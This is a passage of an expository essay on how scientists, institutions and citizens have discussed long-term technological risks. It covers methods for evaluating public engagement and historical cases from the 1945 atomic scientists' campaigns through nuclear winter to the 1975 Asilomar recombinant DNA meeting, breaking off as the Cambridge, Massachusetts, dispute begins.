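# Public engagement on long-term technological risks: how scientists, companies, research institutes and citizens have discussed them since 1945

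## What public engagement is and how to tell whether it worked

Public engagement on long-term technological risks is discussion among scientists, companies, campaigners and ordinary citizens about technologies that could do very large or irreversible harm. Nuclear weapons were the main subject after 1945, and genetic engineering, nanotechnology, climate engineering and advanced artificial intelligence came later. Many of these harms have never happened, and some are existential risks, meaning they could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects.

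Public engagement takes very different forms, such as a physicist lecturing in a church hall, a ministry inviting written comments, or a panel of citizens questioning witnesses over several weekends. Whether any of these worked depends on what the organiser wanted from it, and organisers are often vague about that. The mediator Andrew Acland makes this complaint in *The road ahead*, Stilgoe's collection of essays on British experience with such exercises.

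### Which way the information flows

In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer (2005) listed more than a hundred named methods of involving the public. Some methods appeared under two names, and the same name was sometimes used for different methods. They sorted the methods by the direction in which information travels between the public and the sponsor, the body that commissions the exercise.

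In public communication, information goes from the sponsor to the public, as with a leaflet or a broadcast, and nobody has planned what to do with any replies. In public consultation, information goes from the public to the sponsor. A poll or a referendum, for example, collects opinions that people already hold, without any dialogue. In public participation, information goes both ways, and Rowe and Frewer expect the exchange to change opinions on both sides. All three count as public engagement, so a lecture is engagement but not participation. Confusing them causes a good deal of resentment, as when a sponsor holds a meeting to announce a decision and the audience expects to help make it.

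The scheme does not rank the methods, though many others do. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, notes that typologies often run from the most legitimate form to the least. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 typology, the best known, orders eight forms of participation by how much power citizens hold. Ranking makes sense for someone who cares mainly about power, but it makes less sense when the aim is to tell people near a reactor what to do after a leak, because a leaflet would do that better than a citizens' panel.

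On Rowe and Frewer's view, a communication exercise succeeds if people understand the information, whether or not they agree with the sponsor. Suppose an institute sends a leaflet about engineered pandemics to a thousand households. Support for more government spending on the problem rises from 40 to 55 percent, while scores on a factual quiz stay flat. The leaflet has persuaded people, with no measured gain in their knowledge. It would have succeeded as communication if quiz scores had risen, even if support had not changed. Because good information sometimes changes opinions too, evaluators have to measure knowledge and opinion separately to avoid confusing communication with persuasion.

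The deficit model is the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it. Anyone who holds it will tend to take agreement as proof of understanding. An institute that warns of a danger can make a similar mistake by assuming that people who are not worried do not know enough about the danger.

### Reasons to engage, and the test that each implies

Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments for involving lay people in decisions about risk. The normative argument is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in what may harm them, and leaving the decision to technicians denies them that right. The substantive argument is that lay judgements can be as sound as those of specialists, or sounder. The instrumental argument is that people see a decision they helped to make as more legitimate, and that such a decision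 is easier to carry out.

The rights argument implies that an exercise should be judged by access, meaning whether the affected people took part on fair terms and whether what they said could have changed the outcome. An exercise can pass this test even if nobody learned anything.

Under the knowledge argument, engagement worked if the participants supplied something that the specialists lacked. Schmid (2016) recalls in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, after the Chernobyl accident, sheep farmers in northwest England made better predictions than visiting scientists because they knew how their animals grazed. Engagement with a dozen such farmers would succeed by this standard, and it would hardly matter that they were not representative of the British population.

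The acceptance argument implies judging engagement by whether people later accept the decision, including those who wanted a different one. A manipulative exercise could pass this test. The science policy scholar Andy Stirling argues in *"Opening up" and "closing down"* that organisers can frame participation to justify a particular decision just as easily as they can frame expert analysis.

Real exercises mix these motives. In *The Future of Science Governance*, Chilvers and Macnaghten (2011) reviewed 17 dialogues co-funded by Sciencewise, a British government programme, and found all three arguments in use. The programme's guidance had moved from seeking the public's acceptance towards learning from its knowledge. They were less sure that practice had followed, since some projects still asked the public narrow questions or mostly lectured it.

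Evidence for the acceptance argument tends to come from failures. Involve, a British charity that promotes and runs public participation, blames a lack of early engagement for the halting of genetically modified foods in many countries and for the failure of a £1.5 billion home insulation scheme, which the British government launched in 2020 and scrapped six months later. The insulation scheme supports the knowledge argument better, because it ran into trouble over the accreditation of builders, where officials didn't know what builders knew. Nobody can test whether a citizens' panel would have changed the outcome in either case, and Involve has an interest in concluding that it would.

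### Six yardsticks

Rowe and Frewer (2000), in *Public Participation Methods*, proposed nine criteria for judging an exercise. Five concern whether the wider public will accept it:

- the participants represent the affected population
- the organisers are independent
- the public comes in early
- the result influences policy
- outsiders can see how the process works

The other four criteria concern the quality of the process: whether participants have the information and time they need, the task is clear, the discussion is structured, and the cost is reasonable. Rowe and Frewer based most of their criteria on the opinions of academics and practitioners, because few experiments existed, and they did not claim to know which matter most.

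Six criteria keep the core of this list and apply to both lecture tours and citizens' assemblies. Reach is the number of people who took part or took in the message, compared with the number the issue concerns. Leaflets thrown away unread do not count. Representativeness is how closely participants resemble the affected population. Learning is what participants and specialists understand afterwards that they did not understand before, so evaluators need to measure understanding at both points. The organiser's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the witnesses and who writes the summary.

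Influence means that the exercise changed a decision, and it is the hardest of the six to establish. *Maximising the policy impact of PE* (2014), where PE stands for public engagement, describes a widely recognised lack of credible evidence about influence. It suggests that the main obstacle may be inside government, which would have to track what it did with the results.

The last measure is how much trust people have afterwards, assessed separately for participants and onlookers. More trust is not always better. If people discover that an organiser hid a financial interest, a fall in trust is the right response.

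### An open meeting and a panel drawn by lot

An invented case shows how measures of success can conflict. The science academy of a country with ten million adults wants to know whether to fund research on a technique that carries a small chance of a catastrophic accident. It could hire a hall for an evening, advertise, and get 600 volunteers. Or it could write to 6,000 people picked at random, of whom 300 accept, and choose 60 of those by lot so that the group matches the census on age, sex, region and education. The 60 would then meet for four days.

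Choosing members by lot is called sortition. The group of 60 is a mini-public, a small body that resembles the population, hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Citizens' juries, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies are all mini-publics, and the first two usually have fewer than 20 members.

| Yardstick | Open meeting, 600 volunteers | Panel of 60 drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low, though ten times that of the panel | Very low, unless the press covers the report |
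| Representativeness | Low: people who care already and have the evening free | Moderate: matches the census, but 95 percent of those invited did not accept |
| Learning | Low for most of the hall | High, if the briefing is sound |
| Independence of the organiser | Weak: the academy runs the evening | Weak, unless outsiders choose the witnesses |
| Influence on a decision | Low, unless a large crowd alarms the academy | Uncertain; better if the academy promises a public reply |
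| Trust afterwards | Could go either way | Probably up among the 60, unknown among everyone else |

The gap in learning comes mostly from how much time each person has to speak. If the evening leaves 40 minutes for the audience and each speaker takes two minutes, 20 of the 600 people get to speak. If the panel spends three hours a day in discussion at tables of six, each member has about two hours of talking time over the four days.

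Judging whether a panel is representative needs more care, because a panel of 60 is a poor opinion poll. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a vote of 35 to 25 in favour is compatible with most of the country being against. A view held by 5 percent of the population has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being absent from the panel, and a view held by 1 percent is more likely to be absent than present. A random sample of 600 would cut the margin to about 4 points, but that figure doesn't apply to 600 volunteers. A panel can still indicate what ordinary people might conclude if they had the time and the evidence.

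These scores are close to those of Rowe and Frewer, who rated public hearings low on representativeness and citizens' juries moderate. They called the influence of juries variable and not guaranteed, and said their ratings were largely their own opinion.

The panel is not the best method for every purpose. An academy that wants to find out who objects and why may learn more from 600 people who feel strongly, some of whom will know things the academy does not. Rowe and Frewer expected the best designs to be hybrids.

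There is also some evidence that format matters less than its advocates think. Chess and Purcell (1999), in *Public participation and the environment*, reviewed studies of public meetings, workshops and community advisory committees and concluded that the form did not determine success. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues cite a similar finding and trace most failures to conflicting expectations and to how little of the result reaches policy. Chess and Purcell's review did not cover panels drawn by lot, so it does not settle the comparison above. It does suggest asking, before choosing a format, whether any decision-makers have agreed to consider the results.

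### What makes long-term risks harder to discuss

Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened rest on models and judgement, because there are no past cases to count. A town debating a dangerous junction, by comparison, can count the crashes. Evaluators therefore have no known correct answers against which to check what participants learned about such a catastrophe. At most, a good exercise can teach participants how the argument about the risk works and where it is weakest. Starting early, while research can still change direction (upstream engagement), adds to the difficulty because participants have no product to react to.

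Specialists' estimates of the probability of the same event may also differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that citizens do not need to judge the science behind a policy if they can tell which experts are trustworthy and whether those experts agree. She shows that this is easy for global warming. This approach helps much less where trustworthy experts disagree. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (Fiorino, 1989) describes Dorothy Nelkin's studies of two such disputes, over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's airport, in which people trusted the experts who backed their own side. Most members of a citizens' panel arrive without a side, so the organiser's choice of witnesses could settle the result. The panel therefore needs to hear the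 full range of estimates and why they differ.

Many of the people a long-term risk would harm are not yet born. Rowe and Frewer want participants to represent everyone affected, including people in other countries, but people who are not yet born cannot be selected to take part. Someone else has to speak for them, and they cannot choose or correct that person. Fiorino reports Robert Reich's argument that public deliberation is slow and can stir up conflict, so officials should save it for decisions that are bound up with social values or have important effects on future generations. By that standard, long-term risks are among the best candidates for public deliberation.

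Few organisations in this field are independent. A company that builds a technology expects to earn from it. An institute that studies a catastrophe usually exists because its founders took the catastrophe seriously, and its funding may depend on others doing so too. In the 17 British dialogues, Chilvers and Macnaghten found that the public doubted the motives of those who drive research and had little trust in government where it seemed close to industry. Rowe and Frewer suggest appointing a steering committee drawn from diverse or neutral bodies, but this is harder when most people who know the subject well already have a position on it.

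Finally, some true information is dangerous to spread, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard" in 2011. The details that would best help a panel understand the risk from engineered pathogens would also help an attacker. A responsible organiser therefore leaves them out, and the panel has to take part of the case on trust. Rowe and Frewer advise organisers who must withhold information to say what kind it is and why they are withholding it, because people react badly if they discover the secrecy later. With dangerous biology, even that description can give an attacker a hint, so the organiser has to decide how much to say.

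## Nuclear scientists speak to the public, 1945–1985

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could argue about it only among themselves until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, because they worked for the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under army control. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, joined 68 colleagues in writing to President Truman to oppose dropping the bomb on Japan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The historian Alice Kimball Smith reconstructed the scientists' discussions from archives and interviews in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). According to a summary of her account on Portside, the Chicago group wanted to show Japan the bomb's power before using it, free science from official secrecy, and design international bodies that could prevent an arms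 race.

### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists found a public cause within two months, when the May–Johnson bill reached Congress on 3 October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians, with up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the laboratories exchanged telegrams and telephone calls about the bill for weeks. By the end of October, the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

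These groups founded what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Most of its members were young and had no political standing. Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) reports that only six of the 23 delegates in its Washington office that November were 35 or older. The famous laboratory leaders mostly stayed out. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer all found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Newsweek called the young scientists the "reluctant lobby", and FAS's *President's Message* attributes their reluctance partly to a belief that politics would damage science.

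Other groups joined the scientists' protests. *Fighting for Civilian Control of Atomic Power*, from the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research, recounts that the actor Vincent Price read an antinuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, and that the organisers then publicised the poem widely. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a House committee had begun to overhaul the bill after receiving many protests from scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and in August 1946 it became the Atomic Energy Act, which placed atomic energy under a civilian commission.

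This is one of the clearest cases of influence through public engagement. The scientists were asking for something specific from a small number of legislators, who needed the subject explained and had few other people to ask. The scientists also had a personal interest in the result, since the secrecy rules would have applied to them. But their victory was partial, because Congress tightened the secrecy provisions after a spying case in February 1946, and the new commission went on to build the country's nuclear arsenal. The historian Boyer (1998) writes in *Fallout* that the act created only the appearance of civilian control.

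### Fear and the failure of international control

International control was the scientists' most important goal and, Drueding argues, the one they least understood how to pursue. They backed the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, a State Department plan for an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised version to the United Nations in June. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), negotiators had to avoid an arms race while still sharing the benefits of atomic energy. Baruch wanted penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first. The talks ended in deadlock after a few years.

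The scientists put much of their effort into persuading the American public, mainly by trying to frighten people, even though American voters could put pressure on Congress but not on Moscow. Boyer describes this as a deliberate strategy, based on the theory that mass fear would lead the public to demand the abolition of the weapons. The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article with the words "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and give them some science along the way. A radio play about an atomic attack on Chicago ended with troops closing off the city and the dead left unburied.

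Some people objected at the time. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could gain by cooperating, and the critic Lewis Mumford thought the loud warnings were making people stop listening. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, a leader of the campaign, wrote a year later that it had left Americans "half-educated". He thought they had learned that the bomb was terrifying but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it, and that many had concluded that having more bombs than anyone else would keep them safe. Boyer largely agrees, writing that the anti-Soviet mood and the arms race grew partly out of the terror that scientists had cultivated.

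That verdict is plausible but hard to test. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War could have created a demand for bigger weapons even if the scientists had given no lectures, and Boyer himself lists Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria among the reasons the scientists lost influence. Nobody compared people who had heard the frightening talks with similar people who had not, the way researchers did with messages about AI in the 2020s. Smith's history cannot settle the matter either, because it ends in 1947, before the public rallied behind the hydrogen bomb. Smith was also close to the people she wrote about. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, she lived at Los Alamos during the war and later worked as assistant editor of their magazine.

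Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) instead blames the failure of the scientists' campaign on a version of the deficit model, the assumption that information about the danger would be enough to make people act. The scientists disagreed among themselves and never told Americans clearly what each person could do to bring about international control. Boyer reports that many thousands of people did respond by debating the issue, studying the Acheson–Lilienthal report and writing to their congressmen, but Congress could not have passed anything that bound the Soviet Union to international control.

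The movement had largely shut down by 1950, short of money and under suspicion of disloyalty. Edward Condon, a physicist and one of its leaders, spent years answering accusations that he associated with spies. Drueding found internal memos in which members were told to keep their political opinions separate from scientific fact. This was a sensible rule for scientists speaking in public, but it was partly a defence against red-baiting.

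### The Doomsday Clock

The movement's magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, survived. Scientists in Chicago had founded it in 1945, and in 1947 a clock face appeared on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the clock at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye", according to Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*.

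The magazine's Science and Security Board, a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, now sets the clock once a year. It consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists reasons including more aggressive great powers, the coming expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, record levels of carbon dioxide and the military use of AI. The Bulletin's website still showed 85 seconds alongside its *November 2026* issue.

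Critics usually object that the Doomsday Clock measures nothing. A nuclear war could happen in an afternoon, whereas the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a minute on the clock has no fixed meaning. The Scientific American article concludes that the clock measures how worried the board is. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told the magazine that the number doesn't come from an equation, and he declined to say exactly how the board reaches it. In The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, conceded that the number is "frankly arbitrary" but said that what mattered was the direction it moved. Krauss later wrote that "it's time to retire the clock", as quoted in The Spectator.

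Even the direction in which the hands move is hard to interpret over long periods. The board first took climate change into account in 2007, so the 1953 and 2026 settings reflect different sets of dangers. The board also has little room left to move the hands closer to midnight. It moved them by 30 seconds in 2018 and by one second in 2025, and few readers will know how to interpret a one-second change.

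Defenders of the Doomsday Clock mostly argue that it attracts attention. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, asked in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) whether a plain statement by scientists would have the same global reach. It almost certainly would not, but reach is only one of several measures of success. Bell's evidence, rising traffic to the website, does not show what visitors learned there. An institute that copied the idea would get headlines once a year but need some other way to explain the risk.

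### Private talks across the Cold War

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, spread far beyond the exclusion zone and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* recounts that several men fell ill and one, Aikichi Kuboyama, died. The test led to a series of private meetings between scientists and to a research project that depended on thousands of families.

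The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a statement on the danger of hydrogen bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it days before he died. Russell presented it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Nearly all of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates. They included a Polish physicist and a French communist, which made it harder for either side in the Cold War to dismiss it as propaganda. The manifesto urged governments to settle disputes without war and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

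That meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Twenty-two people from ten countries attended, including seven Americans and three Soviet scientists. They came as individuals, with no authority to speak for their governments, and they talked in private. A Soviet physicist could therefore try out an argument without committing Moscow to it, although he needed official permission to travel. Many participants also advised their governments and could pass on what they had heard. The conferences became regular, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and helped found them.

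Pugwash was hardly public engagement in the strict sense, since specialists were talking to specialists, but it is included here because it reached the Soviet side, which the fear campaign never could. The Arms Control Association credits Soviet and American scientists, sometimes working together, with helping to limit nuclear tests and restrain defences against long-range missiles. At Pugwash and elsewhere during the 1960s, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that even a defensive shield could lead the other side to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had made the same argument to the Soviet premier in 1967, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Pugwash.

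Private influence is less democratic because it can leave out citizens who disagree. Those who wanted disarmament rather than a stable balance of weapons had no seat at the Pugwash meetings. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson says that the elite science advisers behind early American arms control "wore a progressive face" while protecting existing structures, and he thinks they closed off more radical change. His criticism extends beyond Pugwash, but many of its American participants came from that circle of advisers.

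### The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

In 1958 scientists and local campaigners in St. Louis, Missouri, founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. The founders included Barry Commoner, a Washington University biologist who opposed nuclear testing, but the committee's policy was to supply facts and let citizens reach their own conclusions. Parents wanted to know how much fallout their children had absorbed.

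Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, can cause cancer. The body treats it much like calcium. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk and built some of the strontium into their bones and teeth. Scientists can't easily take bone from living children, but every child sheds about 20 baby teeth. The crowns form before birth and during the first year or so, so a tooth lost at age seven records fallout from about seven years earlier.

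The committee began its survey at the end of 1958 and aimed to collect 50,000 teeth a year. Parents sent in each tooth with a form giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and how she had fed the baby. Each child got a badge saying they had given a tooth to science. Volunteers sorted the teeth by these details, and laboratory staff tested them in batches because a single tooth held too little strontium for the instruments of the time to measure. By 1970 families had sent in roughly 300,000 teeth.

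Louise Reiss, a physician and the survey's first director, published early results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s. Later analyses found about 50 times as much in children born around 1963 as in those born in 1950, before large-scale testing. These figures measure exposure rather than illness, and a fiftyfold rise from a very low starting point can still leave a small risk to each child. The sample was not random because families volunteered, though this matters less for comparing birth years than for estimating a national average.

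Scientists and families both learned from the survey. The families supplied teeth in numbers that no laboratory could otherwise have obtained, and in return they got a measurement that concerned their own children. Donating teeth also gave them something to do, which the 1946 campaign had not.

The tooth survey's part in the test ban is harder to establish, and commentators who credit it with the treaty claim more than anyone can demonstrate. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Boyer writes that public fear of fallout, which activist organisations mobilised, played a crucial role in the pressure for the treaty. When President Kennedy recommended it on television that July, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. But the survey was only one of several sources of alarm. Government scientists had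 already measured strontium-90 in milk, thousands of scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling in 1958, and tens of thousands of women had marched against testing in November 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the American and Soviet leaders a further reason to reach an agreement.

In their book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel offer a more general explanation. They found that scientists who challenge the government from outside do better when the issue is timely, locally visible and an obvious personal danger to middle-class or upper-class people, and when the scientists have credibility and a suitable forum. Fallout in milk met nearly all of these conditions. It also had a remedy that three governments could adopt without much trust in one another, because other countries could detect an atmospheric test from a distance.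 That remedy is probably why fear worked better here than it had in 1946.

The treaty left underground testing legal, and the arms race went on. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how the public nonetheless greeted the treaty with something close to euphoria. Attention to nuclear weapons then fell for most of two decades.

### Nuclear winter

Public concern returned in the early 1980s, when a mass movement in the United States called for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The astronomer Carl Sagan, already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, wrote about a new danger in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine that reached millions of homes. On 30 October 1983 he warned there that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze the land. He and his colleagues presented the findings at a conference in Washington over the next two days. The paper by Turco,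 Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan appeared in *Science* on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the *Parade* article. Other scientists had examined the work before the announcement, but most specialists first read about it in the press.

The team had modelled a war of 5,000 megatons, among other cases, and found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons. It also left out the heat that oceans would release to warm the land, a limitation the team acknowledged. Sagan went further in *Foreign Affairs* that winter and suggested a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war might cause a climatic catastrophe. Both superpowers had many times that number, so the finding bore directly on policy.

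Models that included winds and oceans soon showed less severe cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly low probability, though they still expected serious damage to harvests. In 1990 Sagan's own team put the typical summer cooling at 10 to 20 °C in the northern middle latitudes, enough to ruin crops across much of the world.

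The early publicity made this ordinary correction look like a retreat. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Sagan damaged his credibility again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the weather across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later admitted the mistake. Yet the basic idea survived, and in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

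Sagan would have lost little by waiting until December, and giving a range of temperatures instead of a single headline figure would have left more room for revision. On the other hand, Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to his pursuit of disarmament. This is one man's recollection many years later, but he had led the Soviet Union, and the campaigners of 1946 had needed to reach the Soviet leader.

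### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's announcement, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. Afterwards ABC aired a live debate in which Sagan, Henry Kissinger and others argued about deterrence. Supporters of the freeze expected the film to win people over, and some conservatives feared it would.

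ABC had announced the date in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed a national sample each time and found little change in opinions on nuclear policy. For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people both times. Studies of this kind suggest that the film had more effect on how much people thought about nuclear war than on what they wanted the government to do.

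Such surveys can miss small effects. If 500 people are questioned before a broadcast and a different 500 afterwards, a shift of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Yet a two-point shift in an audience of 100 million would be two million people. The weeks of publicity before the film may also have changed opinions before the first survey, and polls already showed large majorities in favour of a freeze, which left fewer people to persuade. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also mislead, because people who chose to watch may have cared more to begin with.

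In *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin, the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that frightening people about nuclear war so often failed because most were already numb, rather than indifferent or actively terrified. They thought more horror would only numb people further, so activists should appeal to anger, love and hope and give people something to do.

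President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war.

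## Genetic engineering: the Asilomar meeting and the Cambridge citizens' board, 1973–1977

In the 1970s a group of biologists warned about their own research on recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, whereas the nuclear scientists had begun speaking to the public after their weapon had killed people. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They then put it into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides.

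Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can pass genes to germs that cause disease. Some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, or carry genes from tumour-causing viruses into people.

### Biologists halt their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg postponed the *E. coli* step after consulting other scientists.

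The worry became public two years later. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, which could then join any other DNA cut the same way. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made time on the last morning. After about half an hour, those still there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish their request, and *Science* printed it in September.

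The Academy put Berg in charge. He met six other scientists for a day in April 1974, and eleven people eventually signed the letter they drafted, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The signatories also wanted an international meeting early in 1975 and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

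Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, agrees that it was, as far as anyone can know. It probably helped that the moratorium covered only some experiments and that the signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique together and were giving up work of their own. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

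### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. They had invited people who were doing this research or considering it, experts on the hazards, and people the session chairs picked. Berg settled the final list. The journalists could listen to everything if they promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

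These rules left no obvious place for laboratory technicians or people who lived near a laboratory. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely by themselves and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. The meeting also had few specialists in infectious disease. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, they admitted they had too little experience.

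Sundaram points out that the organisers also left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent, and Cobb thinks the discussion of biological warfare was poorer without him (*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, 2025).

Participants concentrated on matching precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

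- Minimal risk: staff wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- Low risk: staff also stop sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, and they use safety cabinets for work that could create a mist.
- Moderate risk: staff also wear gloves, and the room has lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air leaks in rather than out.
- High risk: the laboratory has air locks, staff shower on leaving, and equipment treats the exhaust air and the waste.

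Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for a further safeguard called biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which would limit the damage if someone made a mistake. To copy random pieces of monkey DNA, which might contain an unknown virus, a researcher needed both a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. For frog DNA, a low-risk laboratory was enough if the researcher used the safest bacteria available. A few experiments had to wait, including any with genes for toxins or with DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive".

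On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the legal risks scientists would face if someone fell ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the participants more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, which everyone else first saw the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Participants voted overwhelmingly to resume the work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the statement, including Cohen, who protested at the end that he could not support a text without seeing its wording, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the halt to end without such detailed restrictions.

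A new National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* followed on 23 June 1976, after public meetings, and applied to NIH-funded research. The guidelines labelled the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4.

### Harvard's laboratory and the city's halt

Citizens' involvement began with a building permit for Harvard University's plan to convert part of its biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a P3 laboratory. In February 1976, Harvard advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how objections from Harvard biologists reached a city councillor and then, in June, the front page of a Boston weekly.

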